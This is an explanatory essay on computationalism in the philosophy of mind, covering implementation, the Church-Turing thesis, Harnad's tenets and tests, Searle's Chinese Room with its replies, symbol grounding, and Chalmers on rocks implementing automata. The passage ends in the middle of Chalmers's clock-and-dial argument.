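# Computationalism and what would show it to be false

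## What computationalism claims and how it could be false

Computationalism, in its strong form, is the thesis in the philosophy of mind that mental states, such as being in pain or understanding a sentence, are just computational states. A brain, a computer chip and a crowd of clerks passing notes differ in almost every physical respect, but a computationalist would credit all three with the same mental states if they ran the right computation. The thesis is false if some physical difference, such as how fast the parts work or how far apart they are, could change the mind while the computation stayed the same.

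The idea appeared in neuroscience before it reached philosophy. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts argued that the brain is a kind of digital computing machine, according to the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's *Computationalism in the Philosophy of Mind* (2009). Their main evidence was that neurons send all-or-none signals, somewhat like switches. In the 1960s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam used the Turing machine to explain what a mental state is. A Turing machine is Alan Turing's idealised computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a finite list of instructions. Piccinini's *The Mind as Neural Software?* shows that Putnam offered only an analogy between mental states and the machine's states in 1960, but was identifying the two by 1967.

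### Computation and implementation

The philosopher Ned Block (1996), in *What is Functionalism?*, uses a very small machine to explain what a computational state is. It receives a series of 1s and reports after each one whether the count so far is odd or even. It needs two states, and a short table describes it completely:

| Current state | Input | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1 | "Odd" | S2 |
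| S2 | 1 | "Even" | S1 |

Start the machine in S1, feed it three 1s, and the output is "Odd", "Even", "Odd", with the machine left in S2.

Many devices could run this table. One might be a wheel with two resting positions, which turns halfway round at each press of a lever and raises a flag with one word or the other. Block also suggests two people, each in charge of one entry. When a 1 arrives, the person whose turn it is calls out a word and passes the turn to the other. In the first device S1 is the position of a wheel, and in the second it is a fact about whose turn it is. These have nothing physical in common. What makes both of them S1 is their relation to the inputs, the outputs and the other state, and Block's definition of S1 mentions nothing else. Lightly tidied, it reads:

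$$x \text{ is in } S1 \iff \exists P\,\exists Q\,[\,(P \text{ with input } 1 \text{ leads to } Q \text{ and "Odd"}) \wedge (Q \text{ with input } 1 \text{ leads to } P \text{ and "Even"}) \wedge x \text{ is in } P\,]$$

A computational state, then, is identified by its place in a formal pattern of transitions, whatever it is made of. The table specifies the order of the steps, but not how long each step takes or whether the two people sit side by side or in different cities.

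A physical system implements a computation when its states and transitions realise that computation. How strict this relation must be is a problem for computationalism, because a loose version makes the thesis absurd. On the simplest account, a system implements a computation if someone can pair its physical states with the computational ones so that the physical sequence mirrors the formal sequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* applies this account to a rock that warms in the sun from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we label the first and third temperatures "0" and the others "1", the rock has gone through the sequence 0101, just as a switch does when it keeps flipping between two states. Putnam and John Searle argued that, with enough freedom in the labelling, any sufficiently complex object implements a vast range of computations, which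 would commit a computationalist to saying that even walls have minds.

The usual remedy is to require that the transitions also hold in cases that did not occur. If the rock were brought back to temperature T in the evening, it would cool, so its morning sequence matched the computation only because of how its states were labeled. Other philosophers, including David Chalmers, require that each state cause the next. In 2024, Anderson and Piccinini proposed a stricter test, which requires a physical state to carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the computational state it stands for. The rock fails this too, because one can tell from its temperature which of the two "0"s it has reached, but not from the "0" alone.

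Implementation-independence is the principle that if a system has a property in virtue of the computation it implements, every other implementation of that computation has the property too. The wheel and the two people both detect parity because they implement the same computation, but the wheel also needs oil because of how it is built. The principle becomes a claim about minds only when someone adds that having a mind is one of the properties a system has in virtue of its computation.

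### Functionalism, the broader view

Computationalism is easy to confuse with functionalism, the view that causal roles define mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately crude example, in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce anxiety, the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire for the state to end, and wincing or moaning. If a certain kind of neural activity fills this role in a human and something made of silicon fills it in a Martian, then both would be in pain.

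Functionalism does not require a mental state's role to be computational. Block's example of a functional concept is the carburettor, which is whatever mixes fuel and air in an engine. Carburettors can be made of many materials, but a device that only calculated the right mixture would not make the car run. A functionalist could likewise hold that pain's role includes physical effects that no table of transitions captures. Functionalism leads to computationalism only if we also assume that all functional states are computational, which Piccinini does not find especially plausible.

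Having the same function, in this sense, also requires more than behaving the same way. A handout for MIT's philosophy course *24.09 Minds and Machines* uses the example of a vending machine. To be the kind of machine that a given table describes, a device must have inner states with the right causal relations to one another, to the coins and to the cans. A device that dispensed the same cans for the same coins but had different inner workings would be a different kind of machine.

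### Simulating, explaining and having a mind

Three claims about brains and computers often travel together:

- A computer can simulate the brain.
- Computations in the brain explain intelligent behaviour.
- Running the right computation is enough for having a mind.

Only the last is computationalism in the strong sense, and only the last is the main target here.

The claim about simulation looks the safest. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle considers it trivially true because of what he calls Church's thesis, that a digital computer can simulate anything we can describe precisely enough as a set of steps. He treats whether the mind is a program as a separate question, and his answer to that is a firm no.

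The thesis, now usually known as the Church-Turing thesis, claims less than its reputation suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, a common formulation is that a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation, meaning one that follows a finite list of clear instructions for making new strings of symbols out of old ones. The evidence for this formal thesis is very good. Nobody has found a counterexample, and the definitions of computability that logicians proposed independently in the 1930s all turned out to cover the same functions. There are only as many Turing machines as whole numbers, but the functions from whole numbers to whole numbers form a larger infinity, so almost all of them are uncomputable by any Turing machine.

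Whether matter can do things that Turing machines cannot is a separate question, and the entry on physical computation distinguishes a bold answer from a modest one. The bold physical thesis is that a Turing machine can compute any physical process. Radioactive decay may be a counterexample. If decay is truly random, and we record "1" for every second in which an atom in a sample decays and "0" for every second in which none does, forever, the probability that any Turing machine could produce the resulting sequence is zero. The modest physical thesis is that a Turing machine can compute every function that a physical device can compute, where computing means that a user can obtain the values of a function chosen beforehand. Random decay does not threaten the modest thesis, because nobody can use it to look up the values of a chosen function. Copeland points out in *The Broad Conception of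 Computation* that Turing neither stated nor endorsed the claim that machines can compute only what Turing machines can, though philosophers of mind have often credited him with it.

Searle's "yes" therefore holds only if the workings of the brain break down into precise steps, and the formal thesis gives no reason to believe that they do. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, argues that the thesis does not support even the second claim, the one about explanation, which must be treated as an empirical hypothesis. Simulating a brain can also mean, more loosely, approximating its behaviour, as meteorologists approximate the weather. That may well be possible, to a degree that depends on the brain's dynamics and the available computing resources, but it would not settle much about minds. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1991),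 in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, observes that a simulated aeroplane does not fly and a simulated furnace does not heat. A computationalist can agree and still insist that minds are different, but that is the third claim, and it needs a separate argument.

The second, weaker claim is often called "computationalism" too. Piccinini uses the word this way and calls the strong thesis "computational functionalism". He reports that the strong thesis is not very popular, mostly because many philosophers doubt that being in a computational state is enough for being conscious. Someone who shares this doubt can still accept the weaker thesis. Suppose that a person adds two numbers in her head, that a computation over digits in her brain explains why she says "forty-one", and that her feeling of effort depends on some chemical property of her neurons. A chip running the same computation would then give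 the same answer but feel no effort. So evidence that the brain computes, however strong, does not show that computing is enough for a mind.

### Harnad's three tenets

Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, gives the strong thesis its most usable form. Searle had attacked a position he called "Strong AI", whose supporters were meant to believe that the mind is a computer program, that the brain is irrelevant and that the Turing Test is decisive. Hardly anyone recognised himself in this. Harnad rewrote the propositions as tenets that computationalists do hold:

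1. Mental states are just computational states, that is, implementations of the right program.
2. Computational states are implementation-independent.
3. There is no stronger empirical test for mental states than the Turing Test, in which a candidate has to be indistinguishable from a human being.

A program on a disk has no thoughts, but the first repair answers this complaint by requiring that the program be running. The second answers the complaint that a brain can hardly be irrelevant to its own mental states. Some physical system has to run the program, and the tenet is only that it does not matter which. On the third, Harnad adds that passing the test guarantees nothing. He argues that a scientist can compare a candidate with a human being in structure or in function, and that a computationalist, having declared structure irrelevant, can test only function.

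Researchers must also choose how much function to test. In *Minds, Machines and Turing* (2001), Harnad arranges the options in a hierarchy. A system passes T2 if nobody can tell it from a human being in written conversation, even over a lifetime. It passes T3 if nobody can tell it from a human being in anything that people do, including physical interaction with objects and other people. It passes T4 if its internal workings are also functionally indistinguishable from ours, though its materials may be synthetic.

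The first two tenets state the thesis about what minds are, and the third concerns evidence. A computationalist could drop the third and ask to inspect the program as well as the conversation, because different programs can produce the same replies, as with vending machines.

### The condition for falsity

Together the first two tenets expose computationalism to refutation. Write Impl(x, C) for "x implements the computation C" and M(x) for "x has the mental property M". If M depends on C alone, then

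$$\forall x\,\forall y\,[\,(\mathrm{Impl}(x,C) \wedge \mathrm{Impl}(y,C)) \rightarrow (M(x) \leftrightarrow M(y))\,]$$

If computationalism is true, no two implementations of C can differ in M. Harnad calls this "transitivity", meaning that either all implementations of a computation have a given computational property or none do. A single pair of systems, *a* and *b*, would therefore refute the thesis if both implemented C but only *a* had M.

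A defender who met such a pair could reply that C was perhaps too coarse a description, and that *a* runs a finer computation that *b* does not. Sometimes this reply is fair, because the first attempt to write down the computation behind understanding could easily leave out something important. But any two physical systems differ somewhere, and with enough ingenuity someone could write almost any difference into a table and call it computational. If that were always allowed, nothing could count against the thesis. So the condition can test computationalism only if its defenders say in advance what belongs to C and what is mere implementation.

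If a pair survives the reply, computationalism is false, because either M has nothing to do with computation or M depends on C together with some physical property that *a* has and *b* lacks. In the second case, *a* is a hybrid system, meaning that its mental capacities depend on both computational and non-computational properties. Since every laptop has physical properties, a system counts as hybrid only if its mental capacities depend on those properties beyond their role in running the computation.

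The logic is simple but hard to apply, because someone has to establish that *a* has M and *b* lacks it, and nobody can observe another system's mental states. Philosophers call this the other-minds problem. Harnad holds that it is worse than the ordinary difficulty of reasoning about unobservable things. Physicists accept unobservable entities such as superstrings because a theory that posits them would fail to predict the data without them. By contrast, a complete theory of the brain would predict every movement and neural event equally well if it assumed that the brain's owner felt nothing.

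Hauser (1993), in *Reaping the whirlwind*, objects to Harnad that if no behaviour gives even probable evidence of a mind, it is hard to see why T3 should be a better test than T2. The objection has some force, but Harnad also prefers T3 because a model of everything people can do leaves fewer ways to go wrong than a model of only part of it.

Siding with Hauser would not make the falsity condition much easier to apply. Two implementations of the same computation give the same outputs for the same inputs, so their answers give the same evidence about *a* as about *b*. Their behaviour can differ only in ways the computation doesn't specify, such as how fast they reply. Opening them up would show many physical differences, but not which ones matter. Harnad writes that some details of the brain's construction must be essential to having a mind and others must be inessential, and that there is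 no way of knowing which are which. Only the system itself has better access, and Searle relies on this in his Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person carries out the program by hand.

The literature proposes four main differences that might matter. The first is computing power. If the brain does something that no Turing machine can compute, an ordinary computer could not implement its computation. The second is timing, meaning how fast, synchronously or continuously a process runs, not just the order of its steps. The third is space, meaning where the parts are and how they are physically connected, not just which part affects which. The fourth is contact with the world through transducers, which are devices such as light sensors and motors that turn one form of energy into another. Transducers could tie a system's symbols to the things they are about.

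## The argument that a mind must be partly non-computational

Harnad's case against computationalism begins with the Chinese Room, which he takes to show that computation alone is not enough for a mind. He then uses the problem of how symbols get their meaning to argue that a mind also needs physical contact with the world through transducers. If both arguments are right, every mind is a hybrid system, partly computational and partly not.

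Harnad was slow to take Searle's side. He was editing *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* when it published the Chinese Room argument in 1980, along with 27 commentaries, and he recalls being unimpressed by the manuscript. He agreed with Searle that understanding could not consist only of running a program, but thought Searle was wrong to deny that running a program could be part of it. He noticed only years later that nearly everyone else was disputing the point on which he and Searle agreed.

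### The Chinese Room, step by step

In Searle's original story, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with Chinese symbols and rules for manipulating them all over its walls. Harnad prefers the variant in which Searle himself plays the man and has memorised everything. Set against the tenets of computationalism, the argument goes like this:

1. Suppose that computationalism is true, so that understanding Chinese is a computational state and every system running the right program understands Chinese.
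2. Suppose that a computer passes T2, the test of written conversation, in Chinese, and that it understands Chinese because of the program it runs.
3. Searle carries out the same program from memory. He receives the same strings of symbols, applies the same rules to their shapes and sends back the same replies.
4. Searle does not understand Chinese, and neither does anyone or anything else inside him.
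5. Running the program is therefore not enough for understanding Chinese, and the computer does not understand Chinese by virtue of running it.

Write C for the program, M for understanding Chinese and s for Searle. Three claims then conflict:

$$\forall x\,[\mathrm{Impl}(x,C)\rightarrow M(x)] \qquad \mathrm{Impl}(s,C) \qquad \neg M(s)$$

Harnad gives up the general claim about all implementations. Most of his opponents give up one of the claims about Searle instead.

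The computer scientist Donald Perlis points out in *Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind* (Hayes, Harnad et al., 1992) that Searle's argument is aimed at any program. A computationalist therefore gains little by objecting that T2 is too easy and that understanding takes a better program. Searle could memorise the better program too, as long as its inputs and outputs are symbols.

The argument is only against the claim that the computer understands Chinese because of its program. Harnad allows that it might still understand Chinese because of some special property of its silicon.

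### Searle's Periscope

Step 4 relies on evidence that the other-minds problem normally rules out, because nobody can become another physical object to check whether it understands. But if understanding is just a computational state, then anyone who gets into that state will understand and can report it. Harnad calls this "Searle's Periscope" because it lets us see over a barrier that otherwise blocks our view.

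Harnad (1990), in *Lost in the hermeneutic hall of mirrors*, calls the property that makes this possible "teleportability". If a mental state consists in running a program, it can move to any hardware that runs the program. This property had been one of computationalism's attractions because it gave computationalists a way to explain why people find it hard to see how a toothache could be the same thing as brain activity. They could say that a toothache is like software, which is independent of the hardware it runs on.

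The Periscope works only if Searle is the whole system. Harnad therefore rejects Searle's later Chinese Gym argument, in which a crowd of boys in a gymnasium act out a neural network by passing messages. Searle thought it obvious that nothing in the gym understood Chinese. Harnad does not find this obvious, because none of the boys is the whole system, so none of them can say whether it understands Chinese.

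Searle's report is useful only if the state is also a conscious one. Some critics replied that he would understand unconsciously. Harnad concedes that Searle has no defence against this reply, but thinks he needs none. People do know some things unconsciously, as when their fingers dial a telephone number they cannot recall. But these are brief episodes in creatures that are otherwise conscious, and nobody would say that a person who spent a lifetime writing letters he found meaningless understood their language. Someone could use the word "understanding" more broadly, but computationalism would then no longer be a theory of the conscious understanding that people have when they read a letter.

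### A second mind in Searle's head

The oldest and most popular objection is the systems reply, which holds that the man in the room does not understand Chinese but the whole system he is part of does. In *Intentionality and Computationalism*, the computer scientist Dyer compares the man to a capacitor in a radio, which is not itself a radio. He also imagines a football field full of people who imitate the circuits of a pocket calculator by raising and lowering their arms in response to their neighbours. Together they add two numbers, though none of them needs to know what the crowd is doing.

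The reply that Searle is only part of a larger system is a good answer to the version in which he works inside a room, and his description of the room naturally suggests it. It does not work against the version in which he memorises the rules and symbols, because there is no larger system outside him for him to be part of. Defenders of the systems reply therefore argued that the system is inside him.

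Dyer supposes that the program creates a Chinese personality in Searle's brain with its own beliefs. If Searle believes in democracy, the Chinese personality might believe in communism and know a great deal about Chinese culture. Searle would answer questions asked in English, and the Chinese personality would answer those asked in Chinese. Dyer compares this to a program that answers English questions about the programming language Lisp and is itself written in Lisp. Asked what CAR is, the program replies that it is a function that returns the first element of a list. The Lisp interpreter that runs the program returns an error message if someone types the same question directly into it. On this view, asking Searle in English whether he understands Chinese is like typing the question into the interpreter.

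Dyer also imagines that a tiny, intelligent creature has been deciding when each of our neurons fires by following a big book of instructions that it does not understand. He argues that we would not conclude from this that we fail to understand English. Harnad replies that the example presupposes that neurons produce thought by manipulating symbols, which is the point at issue. He also thinks Dyer has overlooked the most likely outcome of Searle memorising the program, which is that Searle gets bored and no new personality appears.

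Perlis gives the more damaging version of the objection. He says a computationalist holds that minds arise at a "virtual" level, a level of organisation that simpler processes produce, as machine code produces a word processor. Searle acts as one of these simpler processes in the Chinese Room, so a computationalist would expect him not to share in the mental life he produces. Claiming that nothing else in Searle understands Chinese therefore denies computationalism without arguing against it. Harnad replies that the Chinese Room shows that a plausible-looking thesis has an implausible consequence, and that it was never a proof. He adds that nobody can prove that a stone does not understand Chinese either.

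The difficulty is that s, in the notation above, stands for both Searle's body, including his brain, which implements the program, and Searle the person, who is the witness. His testimony settles whether understanding is present in that body only if no other mind could be there too. But Searle would report that he understood nothing whether or not there was a second mind, so we cannot learn from his report whether there is one. The only reason to doubt the second mind is that it seems unlikely, and a convinced computationalist will find it less unlikely than Harnad does. This reply is therefore still viable, though its defenders must accept that a person could create another conscious being by memorizing rules and never find out.

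### Whether Searle really runs the program

Patrick Hayes, also a computer scientist, accepts that Searle understands no Chinese but denies that he implements the program. When a computer runs a program, the stored instructions cause the machine to go through its states. Searle instead reads the rules and chooses to follow them, and he could stop at any time. A programmer who traces a program with pencil and paper to find a bug is not running it, and Hayes thinks Searle is in the same position. He insists on this distinction because computationalism was supposed to explain how a mere mechanism could have a mind, and the explanation fails if the mechanism already contains a conscious person whose abilities make it work.

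Perlis points out that a computer's operating system can also suspend a program and return to it later. In the same exchange, Ned Block objects that deciding to obey a set of rules is one way of becoming a mechanism that obeys them. Suppose someone speaks to Searle in English while he is working and he snaps, "Shut up." Hayes would infer that no program was running, but Block infers only that the implementation was defective. Harnad adds that we should be able to define implementation without mentioning minds. If moving a bead on an abacus is a step in a calculation, it is the same step whether a finger or a motor moves it.

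Block and Harnad seem to have the stronger argument. Hayes's rule would also disqualify Block's two people who take turns calling out "Odd" and "Even", and Hayes says that Putnam was mistaken to think that human clerks could form a computer. That is a large retreat from the idea that only the pattern of transitions matters. Hayes admits that his notion of implementation is not yet exact. He also grants that if Searle absorbed the rules so completely that they took over his speech and attention, the program would really be running, and he thinks the most natural description would then be a split personality. In that case his reply also needs Dyer's second mind. His reply could become a serious independent objection if someone worked out an account of implementation that excluded Searle for reasons unrelated to saving computationalism.

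### Neural networks and the three rooms

The brain does not look much like a clerk following rules, so a critic might hope that the Chinese Room argument would not apply to a neural network. A neural network consists of many simple units that send signals to one another through connections of varying strength. Harnad thinks that people who hope this may have any of three things in mind.

They may mean a simulated network, in which an ordinary serial computer calculates one step at a time what the units would do. Most networks in the literature at the time were of this kind. Such a network is a program like any other, so Searle can memorise it. They may instead mean a physical network that runs a symbol-manipulating program. But if computation is implementation-independent, the kind of hardware makes no difference. Or they may mean that some of what the network does depends essentially on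 having many connected parts that physically work at the same time. Only then would the network be a real alternative to symbol manipulation.

Harnad tests this last possibility with his Three Room Argument. All three rooms pass T2 in Chinese. The first contains a real parallel network, the second contains a serial computer that fully simulates the network, and the third contains Searle, who carries out the simulation by hand.

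A serial computer can match a parallel network. Suppose the network has a thousand units that all change at the same instant. The computer stores the thousand old values, calculates the new ones one at a time, and replaces the old set only when the new set is complete. After each round, its stored values match those of the network's units, although it has only simulated their simultaneous change.

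| What the room contains | If only the computation matters | If physical parallelism is also essential |
|---|---|---|
| A parallel network | Does not understand | May understand |
| A serial computer simulating the network | Does not understand | Does not understand |
| Searle carrying out the simulation | Does not understand | Does not understand |

Searle runs the same program as the serial computer and does not understand Chinese, so the computer does not understand Chinese by virtue of that program. The network is computationally equivalent to the computer, state for state. If understanding depends on the computation alone, the network does not understand Chinese either.

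Someone can block this last step by holding that physical parallelism is essential to a mind. But consider what that person must then say about the network n and the serial computer d:

$$\mathrm{Impl}(n,C)\wedge \mathrm{Impl}(d,C)\wedge M(n)\wedge \neg M(d)$$

This pair of systems would make computationalism false. A difference in any other physical property would do the same if the mind depended on it. For example, if understanding required the process to run at a certain speed, or the parts to lie close together, two computationally equivalent systems could again differ in mind. The mind would then be hybrid or simply non-computational, unless computationalists had counted that property as part of C from the start.

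In *The Ubiquity of Computation*, the philosopher Dietrich (1993) objects that parallelism cannot be essential, because neural networks are equivalent to cellular automata, which are equivalent to Turing machines with several tapes. This shows that a parallel machine cannot compute anything that a serial one cannot. But Harnad's argument already assumes this, and is about whether two machines that compute the same thing could still differ mentally. Harnad replies that he was never arguing for parallelism. In his view, nobody had given an independent reason to think it essential, and without one, giving parallel machines a special status would be as arbitrary as giving silicon one.

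### Why speed does not rescue computationalism

Harnad also dismisses appeals to speed. Some critics concluded that Searle understood nothing because a person working by hand would take absurdly long to answer a letter. Harnad attributes to Paul and Patricia Churchland the suggestion that computation might turn into thought once it ran fast enough, as water turns into steam when it gets hot enough. He calls this an ad hoc speculation, and says the same of the idea that computation would become thought if the program were complex enough.

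The proposal's supporters want to hold that understanding is a computational state, and that the computer understands but Searle does not. They cannot consistently hold both, because Searle and the computer go through the same steps in the same order. If the only relevant difference between them is speed, then understanding depends on speed, which is a non-computational property. The defence therefore gives up implementation-independence to preserve the claim that the computer understands.

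Hayes points out that one of two equivalent programs might run a thousand times as fast as the other and pass the Turing Test where the slower one failed. He is right, since very long delays between replies would arouse suspicion, but his point concerns only which systems pass the test. Harnad treats Searle's slowness as a practical limitation that we can ignore in the thought experiment.

Harnad objects that people brought in speed only to avoid Searle's argument, which doesn't show that speed is irrelevant to minds. If there were independent evidence that a mind has to run at a certain speed, then by Harnad's own reasoning it would count against computationalism.

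### How symbols get their meaning

Harnad's own candidate for the missing ingredient comes from the symbol grounding problem. Harnad (1994) explains in *Computation Is Just Interpretable Symbol Manipulation* that a computer manipulates symbols according to rules that depend only on their shapes, which are arbitrary. The numeral "3" does not resemble three of anything, and any other mark could replace it. An interesting computation makes systematic sense when someone interprets its symbols, but the manipulation does not depend on the interpretation.

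Harnad compares such a system to a Chinese-Chinese dictionary used by someone who knows no Chinese. Every entry leads only to more Chinese characters, so the reader never learns what any of them mean. A person's thought about a cat, by contrast, is about a cat whether or not anyone else interprets it that way. Symbol grounding is the task of connecting symbols to what they are about without an outside interpreter. It would remain a problem even if a set of symbols had only one possible interpretation, since that interpretation would still come from outside.

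Harnad thinks we cannot tell from T2 whether a system has solved this problem. A candidate passes only if its letters keep making sense, so once we start reading them as the letters of a thinking being, each new letter will confirm that reading. Harnad calls this the "hermeneutic hall of mirrors", after hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation.

His proposed solution, which Harnad (1993) defends in *Symbol Grounding is an Empirical Problem*, is a robot that can pass T3. The robot works from the bottom up:

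- Objects produce patterns on its sensors.
- A learning mechanism, perhaps a neural network, finds the features that distinguish one category of object from another and attaches a name to each category.
- The robot combines the names it has learned into descriptions of things it has never met. If it can already pick out horses and stripes, it can learn what a zebra is from the words "horse" and "stripes".

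Harnad illustrates this learning with a creature that lives on mushrooms. Some are edible, and others that look much the same are mildly poisonous. The creature falls ill when it eats the wrong kind and goes hungry when it refuses the right kind, and it gradually learns from this to tell them apart. Its name for the edible kind is then connected to those mushrooms through what the creature can do with them, and it would go on picking out the right ones even if no one were there to interpret the name.

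Dyer does not see why the connection has to reach real objects. He says that in a language-processing program, the word "chair" leads to an internal representation with parts for the legs, links to wood and splinters, and perhaps something like a visual memory. In his view, a system that manipulates these representations as a person's brain does knows what the person knows about chairs. Harnad replies that this correspondence may still exist only for the people who interpret it. Dietrich thinks Harnad has won by definition, because he defines computation in terms of shapes without meanings, while other researchers regard computation as thoroughly meaningful. Harnad asks in turn how a computer's states could carry their own interpretation when the sentences in a book do not.

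Harnad has identified a real gap in computationalism, but he has not shown that sensors would fill it, as he acknowledges. He thinks nobody can prove that grounding is either necessary or sufficient for meaning. Ungrounded symbols might have meanings of their own, and a fully grounded robot might have none. He is betting that a system able to pass T3 would have a mind.

### The argument from transducers

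Searle's Periscope also fails when the candidate has transducers. Suppose the candidate is a T3 robot, and the question is whether it sees a statue of the Buddha in front of it. To show that it doesn't, Searle has to do everything the robot does without seeing the statue himself. If he receives only the signals from the robot's camera, he is doing just part of the robot's work, so the systems reply is correct and his failure to see doesn't show that the robot can't see. If he looks at the statue with his own eyes, he does all of the work, but then he sees it.

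Transduction is not computation. A program can describe how light affects a sensor, but it takes a physical device to respond to light. Harnad concludes that any system able to pass T3 must be hybrid "as a logical matter". He regards this as the independent reason that defenders of parallelism lacked, because a robot needs transducers to pick up a cup, whether or not the theory has to answer Searle.

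The failure of the Periscope shows only that Searle can no longer check whether the robot has a mind. In *Transduction and Degree of Grounding*, C. Franklin Boyle (1993) describes an ordinary computer that is connected to a camera and uses the digitised images as symbols. The images are not arbitrary, and Searle cannot be the whole system. Yet once the images are inside the computer, they affect what it does only by matching the patterns in its rules, as any other symbol would. Boyle sees no more reason to credit this system with a mind than to credit the Chinese Room with one. Harnad answers that the test is whether a system has the full range of human abilities, and that how much processing a successful robot would do by matching patterns is an empirical question.

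Harnad's best argument for linking transducers to minds relies on the original Chinese Room. Suppose the T3 robot has a mind. Searle can run any purely computational part of it and report that he finds no understanding there, so the robot's mind must depend at least partly on something else, and transducers are an obvious candidate. But this argument works only if Searle's report is decisive, which Dyer and Perlis deny. Dyer notes that anyone who believes in the second mind doesn't need transducers to explain understanding.

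Dyer also replies that a programmer could simulate the robot's surroundings along with its brain. If the robot were looking at a chair, the program would contain a description of the chair and calculate the signals that real eyes would have sent. As the simulated robot moved, the program would update its position and change the signals to match. The robot would then have an environment to be grounded in, without physical transducers. Dyer adds that even a written test can probe this kind of knowledge. A tester could ask the candidate to imagine putting its right hand behind its neck and reaching round to the left side of its face, and then to say how much of the face it can touch.

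Harnad accepts that a real robot could have a mind while connected to a virtual world, because real energy would still be striking its sensors. He denies that a virtual robot in a virtual world could have one, because he thinks only symbols remain, which people can interpret as a robot and a world. He compares this case to his simulated furnace, but the comparison will not persuade a computationalist, who denies that thinking is like heating.

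The reverse case is harder for Harnad. Dyer (1993), in *Computationalism, Neural Networks and Minds, Analog or Otherwise*, asks what would happen if someone disconnected the sensors and motors of a robot that could read and discuss Harnad's papers. Dyer says that on Harnad's theory the robot would lose its mind, which he calls the "Out of Sight, Out of Mind" problem. Harnad accepts this consequence for a robot that consisted of a symbol manipulator with a few simple transducers attached, but he doubts that such a robot could pass T3. He says that most of the brain, by contrast, consists of sensory and motor surfaces and internal copies that preserve something of their physical form, so nobody could remove the transducers and leave the thinking part behind.

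That answer makes the argument depend on how brains work, and Dyer's remaining objection to it has some force. Dyer points out that every circuit element in a computer also turns energy from one form into another, so if this makes the brain non-computational, it makes the computer non-computational too. Harnad calls the observation true but irrelevant, because anything that runs a program must have some physical properties. He is right that a transistor's physics may matter only because it helps to run the program, while an eye connects a system to objects outside it. But most neurons have no direct contact with the outside world. Their physical activity might also matter only because it carries out a computation, and the fact that they transform energy does not rule this out.

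The case for transducers is also not a case for continuous, or analog, processing. *Grounding analog computers*, a commentary on Harnad's proposal, agrees that states can acquire meaning through transduction but argues that it makes no difference whether they vary smoothly or in steps. Harnad suspects that much of the processing in a successful robot would be analog, but he treats this as a guess about engineering.

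Dietrich considers Harnad's hybrid project interesting and worth funding, and he thinks human researchers might never work out how to build a thinking machine without something like it. But he denies that a more standard computer would be unable to think. His position is reasonable on the evidence of this exchange. Harnad has shown that a robot needs transducers to do what people do, but not that it needs them to think. He also admits that grounding may not be necessary for meaning, which leaves room for Dietrich's view.

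### What would follow from a hybrid mind

Harnad argues that a hybrid theory contradicts computationalism, even though it may give defenders of the systems reply most of what they wanted by allowing a running program to be an important part of a mind. Computationalism holds that mental states are *just* computational states. If a robot's understanding depends on both its program and its transducers, another system could run the same program without the transducers and not understand. This would be so even if the transducers contributed very little to the robot's understanding. Harnad maintains that the whole robot would think, and that its computational part would not think on its own.

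Searle concluded from the Chinese Room that researchers should look for the mind in the causal powers of the brain, not in computation. Harnad thinks he overreached. If the argument works, it shows that understanding is not entirely computational, but understanding could still be largely computational. The argument also gives no reason to prefer neurons to other materials. A designer who has given up on pure computation can still choose among many hybrid and non-computational systems, few of which need to resemble a brain.

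Harnad illustrates the remaining freedom with an artificial duck. To walk and swim like a real duck, it needs something like legs and webbed feet, but it does not need a copy of a duck's cells, so its function only partly limits its structure. Similarly, a machine that could do everything people do would need some kind of sensors and limbs, and perhaps a good deal of analog processing between them. The Chinese Room argument does not require copying the brain's inner workings as well, which would amount to aiming at T4.

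## The argument that only the causal pattern matters

Even if the Chinese Room proves nothing, a computationalist still needs a positive reason to believe that running a computation could be enough for a mind. David Chalmers gives a detailed one in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012), which he wrote in 1993 and later published almost unchanged. He argues that a computation specifies how the parts of a system affect one another, and that a mind depends on this causal pattern. Timing, place and material could then matter only by changing the pattern.

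Chalmers's thesis is weaker than computationalism in one respect. He claims that, given the laws of nature, the right computation is enough for a mind, but he doubts that conscious experience is nothing more than computation. Two physically possible systems that ran the same computation and differed mentally would still refute both views.

### Rocks, clocks and dials

Chalmers first has to answer the objection that rocks and walls implement so many computations that they would have minds too. Searle gave the example of his wall implementing WordStar, an early word processor. Putnam offered a proof of a similar claim, and *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996) sets out the proof and answers it. A finite-state automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and a table of transitions between them, such as Block's parity detector.

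Putnam takes an automaton that has no inputs and simply alternates between states A and B, and he considers a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep altering it. We can therefore call its condition during the first minute s₁, during the second s₂, and so on up to s₇, and then define two broader states:

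$$a = s_1 \vee s_3 \vee s_5 \vee s_7 \qquad\qquad b = s_2 \vee s_4 \vee s_6$$

Over the seven minutes the rock goes through *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, just as the automaton requires. The same method works for any other automaton without inputs.

Chalmers first gives the usual answer, that the transitions must also hold in cases that did not occur. If conditions around the rock had been slightly different at 12:03, it might have ended up in a state on neither list. And if the automaton has states that it never enters in those seven minutes, nothing in the rock corresponds to them.

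He then shows that this answer is not enough. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which is any part that reliably goes through a sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which is any part that stays in whatever position someone leaves it. Marks on the rock can serve as a dial. Write [*i*, *j*] for clock state *i* and dial position *j*. If the dial is at 1, we can pair [1, 1], [2, 1], [3, 1] and so on with the states that the automaton actually goes through. If state C never comes up, we can pair [1, 2] with C, [2, 2] with the state that follows C, and continue until no states are left over. Every transition is now reliable, including those that would have happened if the dial had been at 2. So anything with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs.

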